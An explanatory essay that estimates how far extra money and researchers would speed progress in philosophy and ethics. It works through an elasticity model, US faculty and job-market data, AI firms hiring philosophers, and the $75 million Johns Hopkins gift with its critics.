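# Would more money and researchers speed up philosophy and ethics?

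## What would it mean for philosophy to go faster?

Philosophy deals with questions that nobody yet knows how to settle by experiment or proof, such as what makes an action right, what a mind is, and how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Ethics is the part concerned with how to act and what to value. The work is mostly reading, thinking, arguing and writing, so funders can mainly buy people's time. Economists have long studied what such spending yields in science and engineering. Estimating how much faster philosophy would advance with more money and researchers requires some account of how money could lead to progress and what would count as progress.

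### The worry behind the question

Some writers fear that technical power is growing faster than people's understanding of what to do with it, and they propose more philosophical work as one remedy. This fear predates the current generation of AI. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that humanity would soon have even greater powers to transform its surroundings, itself and its successors. Clay and Ontiveros quote that passage at the start of *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, which argues for building better tools for philosophers.

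Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has written on AI safety for many years, describes philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) as the method people fall back on when they have no established one. It may work on any problem, but it is very slow. A person can spend a whole life on one philosophical problem without becoming very confident in an answer, and humanity has worked on some of them for thousands of years. Meanwhile, technology keeps raising questions that people need to answer, such as whether moral concern should extend to learning algorithms. Dai argues that a civilisation that used powerful AI to pursue mistaken philosophical ideas could waste value on an astronomical scale.

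One can narrow the gap between the two speeds from either side. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Differential intellectual progress* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who define the term as prioritizing intellectual work that reduces risk over work that increases it. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai argues for slowing the faster side with a pause in AI development, which would give people more time for philosophical work, among other things. The alternative is to speed up philosophy by funding more of it.

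In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai complains that almost nobody works on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophers are doing when they reason well, even while other parts of AI safety attract money and talent. Dai considers personally funding a prize or a grant programme but leans against it, partly because the return is so uncertain and partly for fear of attracting people who do not think well enough. One critic replied, much more harshly, that philosophy done without regular contact with reality tends to absorb clever young people until their funding runs out, and that they would learn more by building institutions or companies. Neither Dai nor the critic had an estimate of what an extra grant would produce, and without one it is hard to say who is right.

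The worry is still current. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), Dai and the interviewer Fin Moorhouse discuss whether the wisdom of AI systems must lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

### Five steps from money to use

Money reaches philosophical progress, if it reaches it, through a chain of five steps:

1. Money: someone gives a grant, endows a post or raises a department's budget.
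2. Research time: people spend more hours on philosophy than they otherwise would have.
3. Published work: those hours result in more papers and books.
4. New ideas or better-supported answers: some of the papers and books contain something that was missing before.
5. Acceptance and use: other philosophers come to agree with the new idea or build on it, or people outside the field act on it.

Growth at one step can fail to produce growth at the next. The best-known reason more money may not buy more research time is that it can raise pay instead. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending goes to salaries. The number of trained researchers responds only weakly to higher pay, so when the American government spent more on research, a good part of the increase went into higher wages for existing researchers. Physicists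 and aeronautical engineers, whose work had military uses, gained most. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. How far this applies to philosophy depends on whether trained philosophers are scarce. If many of them would take a research post at today's salary but cannot find one, new money can fund posts instead of raises.

More research time need not mean more publications. A philosopher with a free year may read more widely, or may finish a draft, see what is wrong with it and throw it away. That would look like a failure at the third step, but it could be a gain at the fourth if the result is one good paper instead of two weak ones. A count of publications can therefore understate progress at later steps. It can also overstate it, because ten papers may share a single idea when their authors all find the same objection or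 reply to the same article.

There is also a delay between someone having an idea and a community accepting it. Ross (2020), in *How intellectual communities progress*, argues that intellectual progress belongs to the community as a whole, and points out that many celebrated theories were at first so controversial that nobody counted as knowing them. On this view, a discovery starts a process that may be slow or may stall. David Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, explains that it often stalls in philosophy because almost every argument for a large conclusion has some premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much. The opponent denies it, repairs the original position and carries on. Both sides then understand the issue better but still disagree, which Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement".

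Getting an idea used outside philosophy is a further hurdle, since it can convince specialists and no one else. Under Dai's post *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a commenter predicted that even a complete solution to the foundations of ethics would go unused, because the people who needed it would not accept it if it were offered to them. Dai replied that this was a serious worry. If the commenter is right, then for Dai's purposes money spent on the first four steps achieves little until somebody also works on the fifth.

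### Elasticity: how much gets through

Economists use elasticity to measure how much a result responds to an input. It is the percentage change in the result for each 1% change in the input. With an elasticity of 1, the result grows in proportion to the input. With an elasticity of 0.5, 10% more input raises the result by about 5%, and with an elasticity of 0, more input doesn't change the result.

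If the elasticity stays the same however large the input grows, the relation has a simple form:

result = k × input^e

Here e is the elasticity and k is a constant that sets the scale. When the result of one step is the input of the next, the exponents multiply. Suppose that research time responds to money with an elasticity of 0.8, published work responds to research time with 0.5, and new ideas respond to published work with 0.5. The overall elasticity from money to new ideas is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. If a funder doubles the money, each step passes on a smaller increase than it received:

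| Step | Elasticity with respect to the step before | Level after the money doubles (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | – | 2.00 |
| Research time | 0.8 | 1.74 |
| Published work | 0.5 | 1.32 |
| New ideas | 0.5 | 1.15 |

Doubling the money multiplies the number of new ideas by 2 to the power 0.2, an increase of about 15%. (Multiplying the percentage increase in money by 0.2 is accurate only for small increases, and would give 20% here.) A field producing 15% more each year than before would do ten years' work in about eight years and eight months. Doubling the flow of ideas at this elasticity would take 32 times the money. The example also leaves out whether ideas are accepted and used. If that last step had an elasticity of 0.5, the total elasticity would fall to 0.1, and doubling the money would increase the number of ideas accepted and used by only 7%.

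No single link has to be very weak for the final figure to be small, because the links multiply. The first, at 0.8, loses little, and the other two pass on half of any small percentage increase. A funder can therefore learn little about the whole chain from a good result at one link, such as a sharp rise in publications after a grant.

The numbers in the example are invented, but an overall elasticity of 0.2 is realistic. In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar elasticity for American energy research. Governments tend to fund promising fields, which would have grown anyway. To account for this, they predicted how much Congress would grant each technology from the Department of Energy's request and the political situation, and treated the remaining variation in grants as close to random. Their preliminary estimate is an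 elasticity of 0.2 to 0.4, both for doctoral dissertations on energy and for patents. At that rate, doubling the funding would produce 15 to 32% more of each.

Two differences matter when applying this range to philosophy. First, energy research needs laboratories and equipment, so its cost per dissertation, which Dugoua and colleagues put at 3 to 6 million dollars, can't be used to estimate the cost of a philosopher's time. Second, a dissertation shows only that someone did the research and wrote it up, which corresponds to the second and third steps in the five-step chain. If philosophy had the same elasticity up to that point, but each small percentage increase in dissertations led to only half that percentage increase in new ideas, its overall elasticity would be between 0.1 and 0.2.

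Multiplying the elasticities also assumes that each one is constant, although a doubling is a large change for any field and the last researchers hired may contribute less, or more, than the average. The method further assumes that all the benefit passes through the steps in order. If extra time makes papers better but not more numerous, a calculation that relies on the number of papers will miss the gain.

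### What there would be more of

An increase of 15% has to be an increase in something, and in philosophy there are at least five candidates.

One kind of philosophical progress is agreement on answers. Chalmers defines convergence over a period as the increase in agreement on the questions that seemed big at its start. The definition uses those questions because disagreement is part of what makes a question seem big, so looking only at today's big questions would always understate progress. Another kind of progress is the removal of errors and bad arguments. For example, philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief but not knowledge. Chalmers thinks philosophers are especially good at agreeing on negative results like this one.

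New distinctions and questions are a third kind. Clay and Ontiveros, building on Ross, count it as progress when philosophers hold more true views, and also when they get closer to such views by noticing an alternative or formulating a question worth asking. Formal tools, such as systems of logic or theories of rational choice, are a fourth. Dai observes that philosophers have often worked out methods for science and mathematics and left the individual problems to the people who used those methods. The last candidate is a change in laws, professional rules or habits that results from a philosophical argument. It is hard to tell how much credit philosophy deserves for such changes. Philosophers now agree that all people are equal, but Chalmers suggests that their agreement reflects a change in society at large, in which case society may have influenced philosophy more than the reverse.

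How much money speeds up philosophy depends on which of these we mean by "faster". Suppose a funder doubles the number of people working on free will. The larger group will probably find more flaws in existing arguments, draw more distinctions, and work out more defensible versions of each position. Agreement on any one position could easily fall. The elasticity would then be positive for errors removed and zero or negative for answers agreed on, so two observers of the same programme could correctly report opposite results.

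Resolving Dai's worry would take a great deal of progress. In the forum comments, Dai says that good collective reflection on values seems to require a breakthrough about how to deliberate at all, one so convincing that everyone eventually accepts it. Getting a government to stop relying on a bad argument would take far less progress, and extra researchers might achieve that much sooner.

None of the five has an accepted unit. Papers and citations are easy to count, but they measure activity at the third step or attention to it. Agreement is measurable in principle, but Chalmers points out that a proper test would need surveys of philosophers from 1809, 1909 and recent years, plus matching surveys in the sciences, and nobody carried them out. Refutations and distinctions vary in importance, so a simple count would give Gettier's counterexamples the same weight as the correction of a slip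 in a footnote. Changed practice usually has many causes. The answers to philosophical questions are also generally unverifiable, a more basic difficulty that Bentham's Bulldog raises about machines in *Can AI do philosophy?* and that applies equally to people. An engineer can test whether a new battery holds more charge, but a funder who has paid for ten years of work on the foundations of ethics has no comparable test and has to rely on the judgement of other philosophers, who may well disagree.

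## How many philosophers are there, and who pays them?

Professional philosophers number in the thousands, and nearly all of them teach at universities. The best count covers the United States. Bradburn, Townsend and colleagues (2025) surveyed department chairs for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in *Philosophy Departments Today*. They estimate that 744 American departments were awarding philosophy degrees in autumn 2023 and employed 8,620 people. The average department had 12 members, but half had eight or fewer, and only 120 departments awarded doctorates.

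About two thirds of these philosophers had a permanent post (tenure) or were on probation for one (the tenure track). Bradburn and colleagues give the share as 63% in their summary, but the counts in their tables (4,630 tenured and 1,080 on the tenure track) come to 66%. Another 1,150 taught full-time on other contracts, and 1,760 taught part-time. All these numbers are estimates from a sample in which 49% of departments replied. They also leave out most two-year colleges, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous' *A Trove of Data about Philosophy Departments in the US*. Those colleges do a lot of teaching but little research, so the omission matters less here than it would in a count of teachers.

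### Is the profession growing?

The 2023 count is 28% higher than the Academy's 2017 count of 6,735, but the two counts do not cover the same departments. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Profile of Philosophy Departments (HDS 3)*, the 2017 survey followed departments that were already granting degrees in 2012, whereas the 2023 survey sampled from all departments. Bradburn and colleagues accept only the 2012 round as comparable with their own. White, Chu and Czujko (2014) estimated in *The 2012-13 Survey of Humanities Departments at Four-Year Institutions* that there were 7,830 philosophers that year.

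| United States | 2012 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments | 754 | 744 | −1% |
| All faculty | 7,830 | 8,620 | +10% |
| Tenured or on the tenure track | 5,400 | 5,710 | +6% |
| Full-time on other contracts | 830 | 1,150 | +39% |
| Part-time | 1,600 | 1,760 | +10% |
| Bachelor's degrees a year | 9,850 | 8,170 | −17% |

That is growth of less than 1% a year, and sampling error could account for some of it. More recent figures suggest a decline. Departments made 410 permanent hires for the 2023–24 academic year, but they had lost an average of 620 people a year over the previous two years, 58% of them to retirement. Those departures may include people on temporary contracts, which would make the loss look worse than it is. When Bradburn and colleagues asked chairs about the period since 2020, 39% thought their tenure-line staff had shrunk and 17% thought it had grown. A quarter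 expected it to shrink further.

For comparison, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Classical Studies* reports 1,920 faculty in 276 departments in 2012, which made the field about a quarter the size of philosophy. A slightly larger share of its faculty held tenure-line posts. Classical studies is less theoretical than philosophy, but it also needs no laboratories and is funded mainly through teaching.

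### Students pay for the research

*The Demand for Philosophers*, by the editor of Daily Nous, the profession's main news site, argues that philosophy's basic market is undergraduates. Most philosophers are employed because they teach, and the job leaves some of them time for research. Few of their students specialize in philosophy. American philosophy departments filled 557,090 course places in the autumn of 2023. Even if all 19,490 third- and fourth-year philosophy majors had taken four philosophy courses that term, they would have filled only 14% of those places.

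The rest went mostly to students of other subjects, many of whom need a philosophy course to graduate. One teacher who commented on the *Daily Nous* article works at a college where every undergraduate must take a one-semester introduction and few degrees require any more philosophy. If such a college dropped the requirement, it would need fewer philosophers, however urgent their research. A problem can also become much more important without creating any new posts, unless students want a course on it or a donor pays for a post.

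University budgets matter as much as enrolment. The editor lists falling state spending on higher education among the reasons for weak demand. When the editor first presented the argument at a meeting, the MIT philosopher Sally Haslanger replied that a philosophy department may bring in more from enrolments than it costs. Fritz McDonald of Oakland University wondered whether English departments might be just as cheap and attract more students.

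Research time also depends on who does the teaching. In the autumn of 2023, a tenure-line philosopher taught 55 undergraduates on average, a part-time teacher 73, and a full-time teacher off the tenure track 101. Multiplying these averages by the headcounts shows that people outside the tenure system, a third of the staff, did 44% of the teaching. Their number also grew faster, accounting for 480 of the 790 people the profession added between 2012 and 2023, so the profession's capacity for research grew less than its headcount.

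### How much research is that?

The natural unit for research capacity is the philosopher-year, meaning one person's full-time research for one year, excluding teaching and administration. Estimating how many the United States produces requires assumptions about how philosophers divide their time. Contracts at research universities commonly allot 40% of that time to research. Elsewhere the share is probably much lower. In a survey by White and colleagues, 83% of departments at research universities called publications essential for tenure, compared with 36% at undergraduate colleges and 38% at the institutions in between.

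| Group (2023) | People | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure-line, research universities | 3,690 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Tenure-line, other institutions | 2,020 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Full-time, off the tenure track | 1,150 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Part-time | 1,760 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Philosopher-years** | | **1,100** | **2,000** | **2,700** |

The headcounts come from Bradburn and colleagues, but the percentages are assumptions. Under the central assumptions, 8,620 philosophers do about as much research as 2,000 full-time researchers would.

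Doctoral students would add to this. About 570 people start a doctorate in the United States each year. *APDA 2021 Survey of Philosophy PhD Students and Recent Graduates* (Jennings and Dayer) cites an estimate that 27% of entrants leave without the degree, which implies about 415 finished dissertations a year. If each takes two years of full-time research, that is roughly another 830 philosopher-years a year, though part of that time is training.

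The share that goes to ethics is harder to estimate. Of the 1,023 current students and doctoral graduates who answered Jennings and Dayer's survey, 33% specialized in value theory. At that rate, value theory would account for about 660 of the 2,000 philosopher-years. But their definition of value theory includes political philosophy, aesthetics, the philosophy of law and of education, and work on gender and race as well as ethics, so the figure for ethics alone must be lower, perhaps a few hundred.

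On the central assumptions, an ordinary tenure-line post yields only a third of a philosopher-year, so doubling American research would take about 6,000 new posts of this kind, more than exist now. If the new posts were free of teaching, about 2,000 would be enough. Recent graduates in permanent academic jobs told Jennings and Dayer that they earned an average of $78,644 a year. At that rate, 2,000 research posts would cost nearly $160 million a year in salaries, before benefits, overheads and the pay rises since 2021.

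### Beyond the United States

There is no comparable census for the world. The closest is the list used for a 2020 survey of philosophers' opinions. PhilPapers' *Target Population* lists 7,685 philosophers, of whom 6,112 held regular posts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Ireland or New Zealand. The other 1,573 worked elsewhere but had published in English. PhilPapers left out departments with fewer than four members and anyone who publishes only in other languages, so the total is a minimum.

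It is a low minimum, because Bradburn and colleagues count 5,710 tenure-line philosophers in the United States alone. In Jennings and Dayer's database of doctoral graduates, 65% took their degrees in the United States and 25% in the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. If permanent posts follow the same proportions, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together have about 2,200. Adding the American posts and PhilPapers' 1,573 gives roughly 9,500 philosophers in permanent posts who work or publish in English. Including people who publish only in Chinese, German, Spanish and other languages could easily double the number. A world total between 10,000 and 25,000 seems reasonable, but the upper end is little better than a guess.

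### Grants

Grants pay for a small part of the work. The sciences bring in more than 125 times as much grant money as the humanities, according to *Daily Nous*. Most federal funding for American philosophers comes from agencies with other purposes. Academic Analytics (2022), a company that collects data on university research, traced 36.8% of philosophy's federal funding to the National Institutes of Health, 35.3% to the National Science Foundation, and 14.4% to the National Endowment for the Humanities.

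The two science agencies paid for work close to their own concerns, such as the ethics of research on large populations, genetics, and the proper conduct of science. Someone with a project on free will or the foundations of ethics can expect little from either and has to rely on the Endowment, private donors such as the Templeton foundations, or their university. If the Endowment stopped funding philosophy, the field would lose about a seventh of its federal grants, mostly for work that the science agencies have no reason to support.

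The university is the most dependable of these sources, at least for people with secure jobs. In 2023, 93% of departments offered some research support to their full-time tenure-line staff, and 33% offered it to part-time staff. Individual donors occasionally give larger sums, as when Johns Hopkins University received a gift for its philosophy department.

### More trained philosophers than posts

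At first sight American supply and demand look balanced, with about 415 new doctorates a year and 410 permanent hires. But some of those hires already had a permanent post elsewhere, trained abroad, or finished their doctorates years earlier. Placement records give a better picture. Jennings, in *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, reports on 6,314 people who took doctorates between 2014 and 2024 at 149 mostly English-language programmes:

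- 40% had found a permanent academic job.
- 34% were in temporary academic jobs.
- 17% worked outside academia, up from 12% two years earlier.
- Jennings had no employment record for the remaining 10%.

The share of graduates in permanent posts has barely changed in years. Jennings and Dayer found that it was 38% for those who graduated between 2011 and 2021, and about 27% of everyone admitted, including those who dropped out. A permanent post can also take a long time to find. Of the 2011 graduates, 13% had one within the year and 55% had one ten years later.

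Job advertisements show no sign of a recovery. *Daily Nous* counted 464 tenure-track advertisements in 2011–12 and 345 in 2021–22. Its *Philosophy Job Market Report for January-June 2024* (2024) uses a separate tally and finds fewer tenure-track jobs, an average of 217 a year over ten years, alongside 302 fixed-term ones. In that series, tenure-track jobs are flat in the main hiring season while fixed-term jobs increase.

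Ethicists are slightly more likely than most other philosophers to have a permanent post. Jennings and Dayer found that 43% of value theorists had one, compared with 42% of historians of philosophy, 38% of those in metaphysics, epistemology, mind and language, and 37% of those in logic and the philosophy of science. Daily Nous' *Placement & AOS* reports that value theory and history were also ahead among people who graduated between 2021 and 2026.

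This surplus of trained philosophers is an advantage for a funder. Goolsbee found that research money partly went to higher wages because trained scientists were scarce. In Jennings's data, about 2,150 recent philosophy graduates hold temporary academic jobs and about 1,070 work outside universities. Of the people in non-academic jobs whom Jennings and Dayer surveyed, 53% said they had wanted an academic post when they graduated. If that still holds, about 2,700 people who graduated in roughly the last ten years would have liked a permanent academic job and don't have one. That is more than the 2,000 needed to double American research time, although not all of them live in the United States.

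Only part of that pool is new capacity. People in temporary jobs already do some research, so moving them into research posts adds less than a full philosopher-year each. Those who left may have changed their minds, since the ones who reported their pay in 2021 earned $162,161 on average, though a few very high salaries raised that average. Still, a larger share of new money would probably turn into research time in philosophy than in the sciences Goolsbee studied.

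### Demand from AI

The philosophy of AI may be the exception, because demand there has risen faster than anyone can train specialists. Lassiter (2026), in *AI in the philosophy job market*, searched the advertisements on PhilJobs, the main job board for English-speaking philosophers, for AI and related terms. The share that mentioned them rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. Lassiter estimates that each year's figure could be off by 10 to 15% of its value, so the share for 2025 was probably between 14% and 18%. According to *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads* (2026), a post on the legal philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, Lassiter's data show that the share has since risen above 20%.

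This is still a small market. PhilJobs lists 273 active jobs, and a fifth of that is about 55. The total number of posts has not grown along with the AI share, so much of the change is probably departments advertising jobs in AI instead of other areas. One reader of Lassiter's analysis guessed that there had already been more AI jobs in 2026 than aesthetics jobs in the last ten years. The editor of *Daily Nous*, introducing the analysis, said much of the activity was the philosophy of AI playing "catch-up" with established applied fields such as bioethics. Other readers attributed the demand to outside funding and to students asking for courses on AI.

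Leiter expects many weak appointments in the philosophy of AI, because few philosophers have real expertise in it. If he is right, a funder who offers fifty posts in the field this year will get less for the money than one who offers fifty posts in ethics generally and lets some of the new people move towards AI over time.

AI companies compete for the same few specialists. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, with Harvey Lederman about to join them from the University of Texas. It also lists five philosophers at Google DeepMind, including Iason Gabriel. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2026 that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers.

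The philosopher Luciano Floridi told *The Economist* that departments were "haemorrhaging" staff to AI companies. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) dismisses this as nonsense because there are still far more philosophy doctorates than jobs. The names collected so far support Leiter. With readers' additions, the *Daily Nous* list has about thirty people, some of whom work for charities, think tanks or governments, or only consult part-time. By comparison, American departments lose about 360 philosophers a year to retirement alone.

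## What does a large gift to philosophy buy?

In January 2018 the investor Bill Miller pledged $75 million to the philosophy department at Johns Hopkins University, where he had been a doctoral student. The university believed it was the largest gift ever made to a philosophy department. Enough time has passed to see some of its results.

*Johns Hopkins' philosophy department receives $75 million gift* (Times Higher Education, 2018) reports a plan to expand the department from 13 full-time faculty to 22 within ten years. The money would endow nine professorships, support junior faculty, and provide $10 million for graduate students and postdoctoral fellows (recent PhDs on short research contracts). A university invests an endowment and typically spends 4 or 5% of its value each year. At that rate, the remaining $65 million would pay out $2.6 million to $3.25 million a year, or roughly $290,000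 to $360,000 for each of the nine additional posts.

That is about what it costs to employ a senior philosopher at Hopkins. Johns Hopkins University's *Associate or Full Professor (endowed chair)*, a September 2025 advertisement for one of the chairs, listed a base salary of $118,000 to $307,500, before benefits.

### Who came

The department has roughly reached its planned size. PhilPeople's directory page, *Johns Hopkins University Department of Philosophy*, lists 23 regular faculty and nine others, though it may count people differently from the university's plan. In the 2025 advertisement, the university still described the expansion as unfinished and promised at least nine new positions by its end.

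One of the best-known arrivals was Jenann Ismael, a philosopher of physics who left Columbia University in 2022. Sean Carroll, a physicist formerly at Caltech, also joined. PhilPeople lists recent work by Carroll, Patrick Connolly and E. J. Green under the department. None of these three appears among the 2018–19 faculty in *Johns Hopkins University*, an entry in the American Philosophical Association's guide to graduate programmes, though the gift may not pay for all of them.

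The moral philosopher David Velleman came to Johns Hopkins as a research professor, outside the regular faculty, on retiring from New York University. Daily Nous' *Velleman from NYU to Johns Hopkins (updated)* first reported an ordinary appointment, but Velleman wrote in to correct it. Because he was retiring, New York University would have had a vacancy even if Hopkins hadn't hired him.

Johns Hopkins University also recruited early-career philosophers. Its job advertisement, *Miller Faculty Fellow and Assistant Professor*, offered a tenure-track post with a salary of $101,000 to $138,000 and gave priority to specialists in early modern philosophy.

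### A higher rank

Miller told Times Higher Education that he wanted to help move the department to "its rightful place among the best in the country". The gift is working by the usual measure, the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a survey in which philosophers score the faculties of doctoral programmes from 0 to 5. In the report's *Overall Rankings*, Hopkins stood 43rd in the United States in 2009, 40th in 2017, just before the gift, 31st in 2021 and tied for 16th in 2024. Its average score rose from 2.9 in 2021 (Leiter Reports, *PGR 2021 Preview*, 2021) to 3.6 in 2024. It does especially well in the philosophy of mind, where the report's *Metaphysics & Epistemology* puts it in the group just below New York University.

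None of this means that philosophers as a whole are discovering more. The 192 people who completed the overall survey in 2024 rated the quality of each faculty from a list of its members, with the university's name removed. A department can therefore improve its score by hiring a famous philosopher, before that person has written anything there. In Leiter Reports' *Ismael from Columbia to Johns Hopkins* (2022), Brian Leiter, who founded the survey, predicted that hiring Ismael should lift Hopkins into the top 25. Ismael's existing books and papers had previously counted towards Columbia's score.

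A rank is also relative, so one department can rise only if others fall. Columbia went from a tie for 12th to a tie for 21st between 2021 and 2024, and its score dropped from 3.8 to 3.5, though Ismael's departure may not explain all of that. Every department's score could rise at once, but scores are little better than ranks as a measure of the whole field. Hopkins gained 0.7 points, more than twice as much as any other department in the 2021 top fifty, while the average of the other 49 hardly moved. The raters judge each faculty against the rest, so they might well have given the same scores if every department had done better work in those years.

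### Nine people who would otherwise have left

The philosopher Michael Huemer called the gift one of the most wasteful charitable donations he had ever heard of. His two posts about it, reprinted in Bet On It's *Huemer on Ultra-Ineffective Altruism*, follow the money through the job market:

1. Hopkins uses the gift to hire nine philosophers who are already successful elsewhere.
2. They go on doing much the same work, for more money.
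3. The universities they left hire replacements, often from other universities, which then have to do the same.
4. At the end of the chain, the profession has room for nine more people. They are the marginal philosophers, who would just have failed to get a post without the gift and now just succeed.
5. Their work is probably less interesting, and more often wrong, than the average paper in the field.
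6. Philosophers already publish far more than anyone can read, so any attention the new papers get comes at the expense of other papers, most of them better.

Huemer concludes that the extra research does slight harm. He adds that the same $75 million could have saved about 25,000 lives at $3,000 each, a figure he takes from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

*Better Spent Elsewhere* (Licon, 2024) argues that philosophy should get less money than it does now. Licon, who teaches philosophy at Arizona State University, divides marginal philosophers into two kinds. Some do poor work, so funding them adds little. Others do good work but would have done more good as doctors, lawyers or medical researchers, so funding them deprives society of what they would have achieved in those jobs. Licon concludes that the only people worth funding are those who are good at philosophy and not much more useful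 at anything else.

Licon also considers the argument that unread papers are worth paying for because great philosophers need many competitors. He replies that Plato and Mill managed with far fewer. He doesn't expect higher salaries to improve philosophers' work either, since professors publish less and are cited less after they get tenure and a higher income. The main study he cites for this is about economists, and it applies only to paying existing professors more, not to giving someone a first job.

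Licon puts the cost of saving a life at $3,000 to $6,000, so the same money could save 12,500 to 25,000 lives. (He writes "twenty-five hundred", apparently a slip.) That comparison matters to a donor choosing between causes, but it does not affect how much faster philosophy would advance, which depends on the earlier steps of the argument.

### How many posts does the gift really add?

Huemer's figure of nine is correct only if universities refill every vacated post. Suppose instead that they refill two thirds of them, and that half the replacements come from permanent posts elsewhere. When nine professors leave for Hopkins, their old universities abolish three of the posts and refill six. Three of the six replacements vacate permanent posts of their own. Universities abolish one of those three, and the same pattern repeats for the posts they refill. In total 4.5 posts disappear, so the nine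 new chairs add only 4.5 posts to the profession.

Two thirds is a realistic guess, because that is roughly the ratio of recent permanent hires to departures in American departments. Junior hires are better value for the profession as a whole, because someone who comes from a temporary job or straight from a doctorate leaves no permanent post empty, so the profession gains a whole post. Licon thought it made no sense for Hopkins to hire junior philosophers when it could hire stars and rise faster in the rankings.

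If each ordinary post adds a third of a philosopher-year annually, 4.5 to 9 extra posts would add 1.5 to 3 philosopher-years a year, or about 0.1% of American research time in philosophy. The yearly payout for the posts would then be between $0.9 million and $2.2 million per philosopher-year.

The rest of the money pays for teaching, saves large salaries for the universities that lost a star, and raises pay for people who were already doing research, as in the sciences Goolsbee studied. A donor who wants a strong department at Hopkins gets one, but there are far cheaper ways to get more philosophical research.

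### Is the last person hired much worse than the rest?

Huemer's critics disputed his low opinion of the marginal philosopher. In a comment reprinted on Bet On It, a philosopher who claimed to be about as successful as Huemer described almost failing to find a job. The commenter had received one offer, hardly worth taking, and then got a postdoctoral post after someone famous intervened. Huemer files such replies under headings like "anecdotal argument", and a single career does prove little. But the anecdote bears on the premise his argument depends on most, that hiring committees can tell who will do good work.

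How a borderline candidate compares with those hired depends on how well committees can predict the quality of later work. Suppose committees hire the 40% of candidates who impress them most, which is about the share of recent graduates who have permanent posts. Suppose also that the impression candidates make has a correlation of 0.3 with the quality of their later work, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. If both follow a bell curve, a candidate exactly at the cut-off will turn out better than a randomly chosen successful one about 44% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, this falls to about 28%. Both correlations are invented, but the real one seems unlikely to be near 0.8, because committees are judging people in their late twenties in a field whose results nobody can test.

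Licon concedes part of this. He thinks most of philosophy's social value comes from a few exceptional people, but admits that they are hard to identify early on. If so, some of them will be among the people turned away, and hiring more people will bring in more of them. This suggests that philosophers hired into nine extra posts would add nearly as much, on average, as those already employed, as long as others have time to read their work. It doesn't show that the posts are worth $75 million.

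Huemer's claim of outright harm also depends on that condition. If readers' attention is fixed, a good new paper displaces another good paper, and the field gains only the difference in their value. If attention isn't fixed, an additional philosopher only has to do something useful to benefit the field, and the claim fails.

### Colleagues, students and voters

Critics also argued that the philosophers who moved would do different work than before. One of them, quoted by Bet On It, said that talking to colleagues had changed what they wrote, and that a department able to plan nine appointments together could build a new community. Richard Bett, who chaired the department, wanted it to grow for a similar reason. *Alum gifts $75 million to philosophy department* (Scharf, 2018) reports his view that the department had always suffered from its small size, because good philosophy depends on debate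 among many people. He added that a department can't be excellent in a few areas and weak in the others, since work in one part of philosophy relies on the rest.

This is a fair objection to the second step of Huemer's argument, but only half of the effect is visible at Hopkins. When Ismael moved there, the philosophers at Columbia lost a colleague. The profession gains only if the new group stimulates its members more than the old groups did. That is more likely if Hopkins brings together people who work on the same problems than if it hires famous philosophers from across the subject. Bett's wish to cover more areas makes such a gain less likely. He hoped, for example, to hire someone in Chinese philosophy, which the department did not teach.

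Several critics complained that Huemer had ignored teaching. Licon addresses teaching but finds only about five relevant studies. In some, students who took philosophy reasoned better afterwards than a comparison group. In others, they improved little, or no more than students of history or psychology. Philosophy students do well on admission tests for law and graduate school, but strong students may be more likely to choose philosophy. Better evidence on teaching might make the gift look more worthwhile, but it would have little bearing on the pace of research.

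Ram Neta, whom Licon quotes from a philosophy blog, defends the gift for its long-term effects. Neta agrees that the donation will not save lives immediately, but says the same is true of all scholarship and creative work. He argues that they cultivate understanding, appreciation and sensitivity, which could save more lives than any charity if every American voter had them. Licon answers that one vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to become informed. A larger difficulty is that Neta describes what philosophy as a whole might do for a country, whereas Miller paid for at most nine more philosophers in a country that already had thousands.

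### Other ways to spend the money

Instead of endowing a senior chair, a funder can pay for research time directly. In a teaching buyout, the funder pays a university to release a professor from some courses and hire somebody else to teach them. Suppose one course takes a tenth of a professor's year and the university charges $15,000 for it. A full philosopher-year then costs $150,000, a small fraction of the price at Hopkins. The funder can also choose people based on their published work, so it relies less on guesses about promise. The best researcher outside an institute who wants to work on its subject will usually be better than the weakest person the institute would hire next, which is a reason to give the next grant to the outsider. But the outsider already has a salary and is already working on the subject, so the grant only speeds up that work.

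Postdoctoral posts cost about the same for each year of research. They draw on the large group of trained philosophers who have no permanent job and might otherwise leave the field, so no other university has to replace anyone. But they end after two or three years. If the number of permanent posts stays the same, many of the postdocs will then leave anyway, and the money will have bought only a few years of work from each.

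A research institute combines such posts with a shared subject. Its director can require people to work on the problems the funder cares about, which a department rarely can, and its members can talk to one another every day. Endowed chairs at famous universities may bring prestige to a neglected subject, but the university might appoint the person it would have appointed anyway and spend the money it saved on something else, so that the donor has only added to its general funds. Hopkins reduced that risk by promising a larger department. Prizes are cheap to run and can draw attention to a question, but they pay after the work is done, so they don't support philosophers who need a salary while they work.

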